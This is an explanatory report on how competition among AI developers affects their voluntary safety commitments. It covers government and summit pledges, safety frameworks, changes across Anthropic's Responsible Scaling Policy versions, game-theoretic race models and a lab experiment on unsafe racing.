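# Competition between AI developers on safety commitments, and whether public pressure and consumer choice change their policies

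## What AI developers promise about safety, and who can press them to keep it

An AI safety commitment is a public promise by a company that trains AI models. It may cover how the company will test and safeguard its models, when it will release them, or what customers may do with them. Most such promises are voluntary. The companies also compete for users, business customers, staff and government contracts, so a promise that slows a company down or reduces its revenue is harder to keep when a rival has not made it. Customers can object by complaining or by switching to a competitor. In 2026, some ChatGPT users boycotted the product over a contract between its maker, OpenAI, and the Pentagon.

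Frontier developers train AI models at or near the highest capability available. In late 2026 the leaders are OpenAI, Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google (which makes Gemini). Meta, Amazon and xAI also train large models in the United States, as do DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and others in China. Several of the Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can download and run the models. After that, the company has little control over who uses the model or for what.

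### Three kinds of decision

Safety promises cover decisions that developers make at different times. The earliest is whether to keep training a model. Under OpenAI's written policy, if a model reaches the top risk tier, "Critical", the company must halt further development until its safeguards and security meet the standard for that tier.

The company then decides whether, when and to whom to release the model, following a set of rules called its release policy. It can hold a model back, give it to a small group first, or offer it only through an online service that it can monitor and shut off. In 2025, several companies added extra safeguards to new models before releasing them because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions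 from over 100 experts.

Finally, a developer decides what customers, including governments, may do with its models, and sets this out in a usage policy. Anthropic's policy, for instance, has long barred customers from using Claude to generate content that could cause direct and severe harm to individuals. Governments often negotiate their own terms, and the 2026 boycott grew out of a dispute over such terms.

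Outsiders can see some of these decisions much better than others. Anyone can read a usage policy, and releases are public. But if a company failed to pause a training run when it should have, probably only its staff would know.

### What a safety framework contains

A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which safeguards dangerous capabilities require. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025.

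A typical framework starts with a list of risks. Most frameworks cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and models that act autonomously in dangerous ways. A few add other harms, such as large-scale unlawful discrimination. For each risk, the company describes the levels of capability that would worry it, how it will test whether a model has reached them, and what it commits to do if one has. Such a promise is called an if-then commitment. For example, if a model can meaningfully help a novice make and use a biological weapon, then the company will tighten security around the weights, restrict access and monitor use in real time. After adding the safeguards, the company usually checks how much risk remains, often by red-teaming, which means having people attack the system to find its weak points.

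The "then" half varies a good deal. Under the version of Meta's framework that Bengio and colleagues compared, the company would not release a model it rated "High" and would stop developing one it rated "Critical". Microsoft's framework called for further review and mitigation at the same two ratings. Nvidia's called for a detailed risk assessment at the highest score, with approval from an independent committee such as the company's AI ethics committee. A company can therefore truthfully say that it has a safety framework without having promised to stop under any conditions.

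The "if" half of these commitments is also weak. AI developers typically do not set explicit numerical limits on risk, as aviation and nuclear power do, and there is no standard outside audit. In most cases, the company that wants to release the model defines the threshold, runs the test and interprets the result.

### The first promises, 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced that seven companies, among them Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had agreed to a common list of promises. The list, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), has eight items:

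1. Test models by internal and external red-teaming, including for biological, chemical, radiological and cyber risks and for the capacity to self-replicate.
2. Share information about dangerous capabilities, and about attempts to get around safeguards, with governments and other companies.
3. Protect unreleased model weights against theft by hackers and insiders.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws.
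5. Develop watermarks or similar tools so that people can tell when audio or images come from an AI system.
6. Publish reports on each significant new model's capabilities, limits and safety tests.
7. Prioritise research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy.
8. Build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Promises that mentioned particular models covered only models more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and anything else then on the market. The companies intended to keep the promises until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. Eight more companies joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

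Nearly all of the eight items are about procedure, and none obliges a company to hold a model back. A company that tested a model, found something alarming, published the finding and released the model anyway would have kept its promises about testing and reporting. There was also no enforcement. Fortune (2023) reported at the time that some of the promises called for third-party oversight, but that nobody had specified who would audit the systems or hold the companies accountable.

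Anthropic went further on its own that September, promising in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training, delay release, or both whenever its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to make them safe (Anthropic, 2023). The policy covered only catastrophic risks, meaning damage on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous germs. It placed its Claude models at the time at level 2. Level 3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to replicate themselves.

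Under the policy, Anthropic would test a model each time its "effective compute" had grown fourfold, even in the middle of a training run. Effective compute is roughly the computing power that training would have needed without any improvement in technique. Anthropic aimed to set the tests to trigger early, with room for a further sixfold increase before the real danger point. If a model triggered a test, training could continue only if the security measures for the next level were already in place. Otherwise, training would stop while staff worked out whether the test had been too cautious. If it had, they would write a better test, update the policy and resume training. If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay stopped until the measures were ready. If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic would lock down the weights at once, and its senior executives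 would decide whether the danger was bad enough to delete them.

Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Start-ups don't usually put this in writing, but it is necessary because a promise to pause isn't credible if pausing would bankrupt the company.

Two provisions dealt with competitors. Anthropic would not relax its safety level merely because other companies' models were already dangerous, which it said was to avoid a "race to the bottom". But in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent, it could imagine loosening the restrictions substantially, in consultation with governments. In its announcement, the company hoped that developers would instead compete on safety, because if other frontier developers adopted similar policies, the only way to get ahead would be to solve the safety problems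 first. It also assured customers that the policy would not disrupt the products they already used.

Anthropic monitored its own compliance with its safety policy. A designated officer reported to the board each quarter, and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that Anthropic set up as part of its governance. The board could change the policy after consulting the trust, and has often done so. Anthropic replaced the policy with a comprehensive rewrite in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

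The idea of a stopping rule reached the rest of the industry in May 2024, when sixteen companies, including Zhipu.ai from China and two firms from the United Arab Emirates, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul hosted by the United Kingdom and South Korea. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, according to the text in the AGORA archive (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). In the framework, the company would set thresholds at which a severe risk became intolerable, explain how it had chosen them, and describe what it would do if a model reached one. In the extreme, the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep risks below the thresholds. Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai also signed in February 2025, MLex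 (2025) reported.

On paper, the Seoul promise is much stronger than the White House one because it includes a duty to stop, but it is easier to keep than it looks. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and judges whether its own safeguards are good enough. It may later change its approach if it publicly explains why, and may withhold details that would reveal sensitive commercial information if the commercial harm would be out of proportion to the public benefit.

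None of the three documents sets a penalty for breaking it. The White House called its list only a first step towards binding obligations. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the Seoul promises but said that regulation would obviously have to accompany them. The European Union's AI Act and a California law known as SB 53 now impose legal duties of transparency on developers of advanced models, though Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that it was too early to assess their effect in detail. Where no law applies, a company that breaks a promise faces only the consequences that other people choose to impose.

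### Who can press a developer

Several groups have something a developer needs and could refuse to supply it:

- Users can cancel subscriptions. Those on free plans have no fee to withhold, only their use of the product, which still matters to a company that wants to report growth.
- Business customers can withhold larger sums, and can ask for safety terms in their contracts before they sign.
- Staff can withhold their work. They also know things that nobody outside does, and Anthropic has a formal channel through which employees can report suspected breaches of its scaling policy.
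- Investors can refuse new capital or sell what they hold. Training a frontier model is expensive enough for this to be a serious threat, if investors ever wanted to make it over safety.
- Campaigners supply almost nothing that a developer needs. They can damage its good name, and they can organise the other groups.
- Courts can order a company to stop doing something or to pay for the harm. They need a plaintiff and a broken law first, and a voluntary promise may provide neither.
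- Governments can withhold contracts, licences and access to their markets, and they can turn a promise into a law. They are also customers, and as customers they may want *fewer* restrictions on use.

Market discipline is pressure on a company from customers and investors who can take their money elsewhere. Much of its appeal is that it requires no new law. It works only if those customers and investors know what the company has done, care about it, and have a better alternative.

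The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished these kinds of pressure in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). A person unhappy with a company can leave it, which Hirschman called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Economists had mostly studied exit. In one of his examples, buyers worried about dangerous cars could band together and press the manufacturer to build safer ones instead of silently switching brands.

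Exit can put strong pressure on a company, but it is a blunt tool. Most people who leave are not trying to reform anything, and their leaving tells management little about what went wrong. A ChatGPT subscription cancelled over military contracts looks the same in the accounts as one cancelled over the price. Voice, or complaint, gives the reason but may do the company no harm, so managers can listen and change nothing. They pay more attention to a complaint from a customer who could leave, but if leaving is easy, the customers who care most may go first, leaving fewer people to complain. A boycott is meant to combine the benefits of exit and voice through an organised refusal to buy, with a stated reason and, usually, a stated condition for coming back.

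### When pressure counts as having worked

Companies announce changes all the time, and campaigners have every reason to claim credit for them. For a case to count as one where pressure worked, four things should be true:

1. A written rule or a release changed. An apology, a meeting or a promise to reflect is not enough.
2. The change came after the pressure.
3. The pressure still looks like a cause once the other candidates have had a fair hearing. These include a rival's move, a government demand, a lawsuit, a technical problem, or a revision that the company had planned anyway.
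4. The change lasted after public attention had moved on.

Causation is the hardest of these to establish. Developers revise their policies so often that some revision will follow almost any protest. Anthropic, for example, put eight versions of its scaling policy into effect between September 2023 and May 2026. A revision soon after a protest is therefore weak evidence that the protest caused it. The evidence is stronger if the company changed the exact clause people had objected to, if it gave their objection as the reason, or if rivals who faced no protest did not change their rules.

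The test will miss some successes. If executives drop a plan because they expect an outcry, no published rule changes and outsiders may find no evidence of the decision. The test also doesn't show whether a change made anyone safer, since a company can adopt a policy its critics demanded that doesn't improve safety.

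## Why competition can lower safety: the models and an experiment

In a race to the bottom on safety, each developer cuts its precautions because it expects its rivals to cut theirs. All of them might prefer a slower and safer race, but none wants to be the only one to slow down. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks. Competition between developers or states tied for the highest average severity. On average, the experts saw a 16.6 percent chance that competition would lead to a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths, within five years if companies and governments carried on as before. These are opinions, and they don't explain how competition would lower safety or when it wouldn't. Most work on that question uses mathematical models.

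### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The probability that the AI works is the winner's safety level, whatever precautions the losers took. If it doesn't work, it causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

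A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. Here e is the team's "enmity", or how much it minds a rival winning. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A company that would lose its whole market to a rival has high enmity for purely commercial reasons.

Suppose that there are two teams, that both know each other's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead by D. The leader chooses a safety level s, and the follower can respond in two ways:

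- It can stay behind. The leader's AI works with probability s, and the follower gets s × (1 − e) on average.
- It can overtake by cutting corners. To make up for the gap in capability, it needs a safety level just below s − D. It then wins, and gets about s − D on average.

Overtaking is worthwhile for the follower if s − D is greater than s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e. The leader therefore does best with a safety level of D/e, capped at 1, which is the formula in the paper. At a higher level, the follower would cut corners and win, while a lower level would add risk without benefiting the leader.

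With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity (e) of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3, and there is a 70 percent chance of disaster. If the leader chose 0.5, the follower would lower its own safety level to just under 0.2 and win, because a 20 percent chance of success is better than the zero payoff from losing. Halving the enmity to 0.5 doubles the leader's safety level to 0.6 and cuts the chance of disaster to 40 percent. The follower then has no reason to overtake, because a 30 percent chance of winning is worth the same to it as a 60 percent chance of an outcome worth half as much. If e is 0.3 or less, the leader can be completely safe.

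A small lead is dangerous in this model. If the teams are exactly level (D = 0) and mind losing at all, neither takes any precautions. This extreme result depends on the assumption that the tiniest advantage settles the race.

### More teams, and what they know about each other

To study larger races, Armstrong and colleagues drew each team's skill at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means skill matters much more than corner-cutting. The table shows the chance of disaster under their formulas with µ = 1, where dropping all precautions is just enough to make up for the largest possible gap in skill.

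| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Adding teams raises the risk in every row, except when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability. When no team knows its own capability or anyone else's, each of five teams has only a one-in-five chance of winning, so it has less to lose by gambling with safety than either of two teams would. When capabilities are public, more teams usually means a smaller gap between the top two. In the exceptional case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against a larger field.

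The other, odder result is that the race is safest when teams don't know even their own capabilities. A team that knows it is behind knows it will lose unless it cuts corners, and the leader has to respond to that threat. A team that doesn't know its position has to consider that it might win without cutting corners, in which case cutting them only adds risk.

Later work doesn't support secrecy in general, though this result seems to favor it. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) found that races with public information are usually less risky than races where each side knows only its own capability. Two sides that can see a wide gap between them compete less. The exception is a highly decisive race, where a small advantage nearly settles who wins. Even in the original model, as the table shows, public information is safer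 than private information when enmity is moderate.

### When customers, courts and regulators are enough

The teams in Armstrong's model have no customers, and no court or regulator can punish them. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, asked when pressure from customers, courts and regulators is enough to keep a company careful.

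Markets push companies to make safer products when customers can tell which product is safer. Accidents also damage a company's reputation, which matters if it expects to sell to the same people for years. Liability and regulation add to the pressure. If buyers and sellers both know how dangerous a product is, and the company pays for the damage, it has good reason to spend about the right amount on safety. Drug companies also want to reach the market first, but they don't usually race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and the market make drug companies bear more of the cost of their failures.

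They expected all of this to work less well for AI. Customers can't judge a neural network's safety by inspecting it, any more than airline passengers can check the flight software. The developer may not know how safe the system is either, and an overconfident developer will spend too little on precautions. Regulators also have trouble judging safety, and companies can move abroad to avoid them. Some of the harm falls on people who never bought the product. Waiting for accidents to reveal which products are unsafe is a poor strategy if one accident could be catastrophic. And if progress came in a sudden leap, one company could gain a huge lead before the market or the courts could respond.

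Competition then makes speed more valuable. A company certain to be first would take whatever precautions customers, courts and regulators made worthwhile. But if it has close rivals, it has a reason to move some of its safety spending into development, which pushes its rivals to do the same. If they all do it, their relative positions stay about the same, but their products are more dangerous.

A race to the bottom on safety is a collective action problem. The companies would all be better off if they cooperated, but each expects to gain by not cooperating. A price war has the same structure, but it mostly benefits the public, which is why the law protects price competition. A race to the bottom on safety can harm the public as well as the companies.

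Cooperation here means keeping up an acceptable level of precautions. The companies can go on competing over everything else. Askell and colleagues listed five things that make it more likely:

- The companies trust each other.
- They all gain a lot if they all cooperate.
- A company that cooperates alone doesn't lose much.
- A company that cheats while the others cooperate doesn't gain much.
- They all lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

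A developer can influence some of these by what it promises and how well outsiders can check it. The list doesn't cover how strong the temptation to cheat is or how many companies it takes to spoil an agreement, but several papers in 2026 tried to work out both.

### More companies, more speed

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model companies that each split a limited budget between speed and safety. Speed improves a company's chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Dividing the same total resources among more companies leads them to put a larger share into speed, which raises the risk of disaster.

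Once enough companies are competing, they keep racing even though building AGI has become a bad bet on average, because staying out doesn't protect a company from a disaster that a rival causes. As Dziuda put it in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." An executive could therefore sincerely warn about catastrophic risk and want regulation that slows everyone down, while continuing to build the technology.

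Larger budgets for each company always bring AGI sooner on average, but in an industry with few companies they can also make it safer, because each company can pay for both speed and safety. Restricting access to computing power in such an industry could therefore make AGI less safe.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tried to measure how much each motive for speed contributes. In the model, three developers go through a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable. Finishing earlier improves its odds of winning a commercial prize. Going slower leaves more time for safety research to reduce the risk of a catastrophe, which at any one developer would wipe out the value of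 all three.

In the main scenario, the three racing developers put half their computing power into capability research. The takeoff takes 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule held all three to the single share that was best for them jointly, the takeoff would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6 percent.

To see where the difference comes from, consider a developer deciding whether to accept one more month of delay. Money that arrives a month later is worth 0.25 percent less to it. The lost month also worsens its odds of winning the prize, which costs it another 2.5 percent. In return, the delay makes a catastrophe less likely. But each developer accounts for only a third of the industry's danger, so slowing down alone removes only a third of what a month's delay by all three would remove. It will accept the month only if the full reduction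 in danger is worth three times its own cost, or about 8.3 percent. Gan divides that figure into three parts:

| Why a developer resists a month's delay | Percent a month |
|---|---|
| Discounting: later money is worth less | 0.25 |
| Shared hazard: it counts only its own third of the danger | 0.50 |
| Contest: delay lets rivals get ahead | 7.5 |

Under the common rule, only the first part remains, because all the developers arrive at the same time and nobody's odds of winning change. Racing developers will therefore wait only if waiting reduces the danger by 33 times as much as would be needed under the common rule.

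The contest's large effect is largely built into the model. Gan assumed that racing developers would spend half their computing power on capability research, then set the strength of the contest to produce that result. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. The contest's share of the risk also depends on the order in which the two problems are removed. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule, but removing it after the shared-hazard problem closes only 39 percent. If racing carries a 25 percent risk instead of 75, the figures are 69 and 20 percent. The finding that the two problems make each other worse holds up better. With either one removed, the developers in the main scenario would spend under 4 percent of their computing power on capability research.

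In the same model, a company achieves much less by acting alone. If one of the three cuts its capability research almost to nothing, the other two slow only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the improvement from a common rule. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about a believable commitment to go slowly, because rivals in their model slow down too. In Gan's model, the rivals' response depends on the size of the commercial prize, and at some sizes they speed up.

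Promises to spend more on safety have a related weakness. If each developer raised safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, the racing developers would feel able to go faster and put the remaining 75 percent into capability research. The chance of catastrophe would still fall, to 54 percent, but it would be 4 percent under a common rule with the same safety spending.

In principle, the contest would also end if every developer published its capability findings immediately. None could then get ahead, and in Gan's model they would slow to the same pace as under the common rule. In practice, developers publish late and keep some research private, and immediate publication would also give their findings to foreign rivals.

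### When two companies can hold each other back

Armstrong's teams choose only once, but real companies can watch each other and react, which can make restraint possible. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, modelled two companies that can change how fast they advance at any moment, while safety research advances at a steady pace. There is no danger as long as the more advanced company stays at or below the level that safety research has reached. Above that level, a disaster becomes possible and would permanently end both companies' profits. Each company earns more as its own models improve and less as its rival's do.

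They compare two ways of playing. In one, both companies always race. In the other, called pacing, they advance together at the speed of safety research, and if one gets ahead it may wait for the other to catch up. The danger of racing determines which can last:

- When it is low, permanent pacing fails, because either company would gain by racing ahead.
- When it is high, permanent racing fails, because even a company with a racing rival would gain by slowing down for a while.
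- In between, both can last.

The middle range exists because a company loses less profit by slowing down if its rival slows down too. A company's profits grow at rate α with its own progress and shrink at rate β with its rival's, and safety research moves at speed g, where full speed is 1. If both companies pace instead of racing, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β). If only one slows down, it gives up (1 − g)α. These two amounts are the cutoffs for the danger, which Fudenberg and Koh express as a constant rate of disaster. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, pacing can last if the rate of disaster is at least 0.5, and racing can last if it is at most 1.

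In one of their examples, with a rate of 0.9, both companies would be better off pacing, but a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced. In this range, each company's behaviour depends on what it expects the other to do, so a believable promise could matter a great deal. Faster safety research widens the range in which pacing can last, as does patience, because the worst danger of a race comes later.

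Secrecy makes pacing harder here because a company can build a large lead by developing a model internally for months before its rival sees it and responds. In much of the middle range, pacing survives only if the delay between developing a model and revealing it is short enough. This seems to contradict Armstrong's result on information because his teams can use information only to decide how much safety to sacrifice. Fudenberg and Koh's companies can also use it to detect cheating, and the threat of a renewed race deters both from cheating. Information about who is ahead may therefore increase the pressure to cut corners, even though information about who is keeping an agreement reduces it.

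### A race between people

The models assume that decision-makers calculate their interests correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and paired them as rival companies developing a technology.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. They also earned experimental money each round, at a rate of 100 units to £2:

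| Your choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The game lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, and tied players split the prize. Each winner, tied or not, then risked a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

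The large prize gave players a strong incentive to choose Unsafe occasionally. In a typical nine-round race, two players who always chose Safe would get 59 units each. If one of them chose Unsafe once, that player would take the whole prize, with only a 10 percent chance of losing it even in the riskiest group. But if both players in that group always chose Unsafe, they would average about 7 units each.

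From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. Players were no more careful at 90 percent than at 60, and their general appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, didn't predict their behaviour. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted both effects. They added the 10 percent group later. Players in it chose Unsafe significantly more often, but two players who always chose Unsafe there would average about 61 units each, slightly more than if they had both played safe.

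The rival's previous choice mattered more. In the simpler analyses, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high after the rival chose Unsafe as after the rival chose Safe. That fits a race to the bottom, in which one side's corner-cutting sets off the other's. However, the finding was exploratory, and in the type of analysis the researchers had registered in advance, the link was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance.

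The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step a player was ahead was associated with roughly 25 percent lower odds of choosing Unsafe next, so players who were behind took more risks. But this result was only just significant, and it lost significance when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates point the other way, with those who were ahead somewhat more likely to choose it again. The evidence for a fear of falling behind is therefore clearest only when both players had just chosen Safe.

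The experiment also does not show that competition itself caused the risk-taking, because every player competed against a rival for a prize and no comparison group developed the technology alone. The players risked only their own earnings, while an AI developer's mistakes can hurt other people.

### When safety also makes a better product

All of these arguments depend on safety work slowing a team down. *Racing to the Precipice* builds this in by subtracting safety from a team's score. If precautions instead made a team faster or its product more attractive, the model would add safety to the score, every team would choose complete safety, and competition would do no harm. If only half of a team's safety work slowed it down, the follower would have to cut twice as much safety to overtake, so the leader could be twice as safe. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety level would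 be 0.6 instead of 0.3.

Writers on AI disagree about where the industry lies on this scale. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats safety and capability as substitutes, and calls the time and computing power spent on safety an "alignment tax". *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that safety is often hard to separate from quality, so fierce competition should lead companies to invest a good deal in preventing many kinds of accident. This is plausible for everyday failures. A coding assistant that deletes the wrong files is both unsafe and a poor product, so its maker will lose customers to a company that fixes the problem.

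The overlap is much smaller for rare catastrophes. Months of testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon do not make the model more useful for writing code, and customers would not notice if the company skipped the tests. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites reports that leading companies rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities as evidence that they neglect such risks. Competition may therefore make AI products more reliable while weakening the precautions that most safety frameworks cover.

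Being first may also be worth less than the models assume. A company that enters later can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and can see what customers want and what regulators will allow. Askell and colleagues acknowledged this, and said they were analysing more pessimistic scenarios, in which moving first brings at least a moderate advantage. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, found that competition can lead companies to release too early or too late. Some release too early to gain the first-mover's advantage, especially when their technologies are similar. Others wait too long because they want to learn from what goes wrong when a rival tries the technology first.

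## Promises that depend on what rivals do

A competitor-contingent commitment is a promise that binds only if rivals act in a stated way, or that lapses if they don't. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all written such terms into their safety frameworks. Much as in the race models, their reasoning is that a company that slows down alone loses ground and leaves much of the danger in place.

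### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause whenever its safeguards fell short, except in extreme emergencies.

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from October 2024, kept the promise but loosened the testing requirements. According to the policy's change log, staff now had to argue that a model was far enough from a dangerous threshold, instead of running tests fixed in advance. The sixfold safety margin became an informal estimate, and full assessments could be six months apart instead of three. Anthropic gave technical reasons for the changes, saying that fixed tests went out of date and the three-month schedule left teams too little time to improve their methods.

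Under a footnote in the same version, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's models would then add little to the risk. It would have to acknowledge the overall danger publicly and press the US government to regulate. The commitment to pause therefore already depended on what competitors did, although a reader of the summary would not have guessed this. At the front of version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

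Version 2.2 also removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves that level 3 security had to stop. Anthropic made this change in May 2025, the same month it activated its level 3 safeguards. It argued that the main biological threat at that level came from many users getting around a model's safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model hardly affected the risk.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026 and replaced most of the earlier structure. It dropped the lists of controls required at each future safety level. Anthropic now publishes the measures it plans to take regardless of what other companies do, alongside those it thinks the whole industry should take. It writes of the industry measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Version 3.1 (2026) keeps the same wording.

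The gap between Anthropic's own plans and the industry standard depends on the danger. For models that could help someone with a basic science degree make a known biological weapon, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its existing protections and expects to keep meeting the industry standard. The two differ on "automated R&D", the point at which AI can do or greatly speed up the work of top research teams. For models at that level, the industry standard calls for a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state couldn't use or steal a model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic plans to run ambitious security projects, log all critical development work, test its models' alignment systematically and submit its reports to outside review. It doesn't make further training conditional on any of these measures.

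The rewrite also added publishing requirements. Every three to six months, Anthropic must issue a Risk Report that describes the dangers of its models and explains why their benefits justify the risks. It must also keep a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals, which it grades publicly but does not treat as hard commitments.

### The three scenarios in Appendix A

Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances, set out in an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". The terms are the same in version 3.4, in effect since July 2026.

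| Scenario | Trigger | Promise | Delay promised? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, until it has the argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument of this kind | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
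| General upleveling | Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

Anthropic decides whether each of the three scenarios applies, and nobody outside the company has to agree. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, interprets it and approves the relevant decisions about training and release.

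A model is "highly capable" if it crosses the automated R&D threshold. Under version 3.1, this could happen if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress ran at twice the rate expected without much help from AI, plausibly because of automation. Doubling the rate means fitting two normal years of progress into one. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and a year at the doubled rate would bring an 81-fold gain.

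Suppose Anthropic is level with a competitor that lacks strong safety measures. The first row of the table applies only when Anthropic is well ahead, and the second only when all its serious rivals are careful, so neither applies here. Anthropic has therefore promised no delay in the situation that the race models treat as most dangerous, a close contest with a careless rival.

These promises also bind only when the evidence is good. Without clear evidence of a lead, or strong evidence about every rival, Anthropic is free to continue, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to tell. A rival can therefore release Anthropic from its promise by being secretive. A rival that publishes convincing proof of its precautions helps bring the promise into force, and Anthropic hopes that such proofs will help companies avoid racing by mistake.

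In April 2026, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that the appendix does not stop it from pausing in other circumstances, and that it "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. That leaves the decision entirely to Anthropic. In the change log, Anthropic describes most of the April revisions as clarifications of what it had already meant.

### The threshold that Anthropic says it has met

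For most of 2026, the two promises to delay could not apply, because Anthropic did not regard any model as highly capable. Whether they applied came into question in the autumn, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). METR agreed, though, that the risk of catastrophe was low at the time. The threshold requires progress to double. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the unredacted report's figures, and that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

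A week before that date, Anthropic had changed the definition. Since version 3.4, steady or slowing progress does not meet the threshold, even if it would be much slower without AI tools. Anthropic said it wanted to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the building of better AI, but had found this difficult to define.

Then, on 10 November, Anthropic told investors in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. Zinner reported that Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and that it was still working out the implications. In a document dated 9 November, Anthropic had said that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain.

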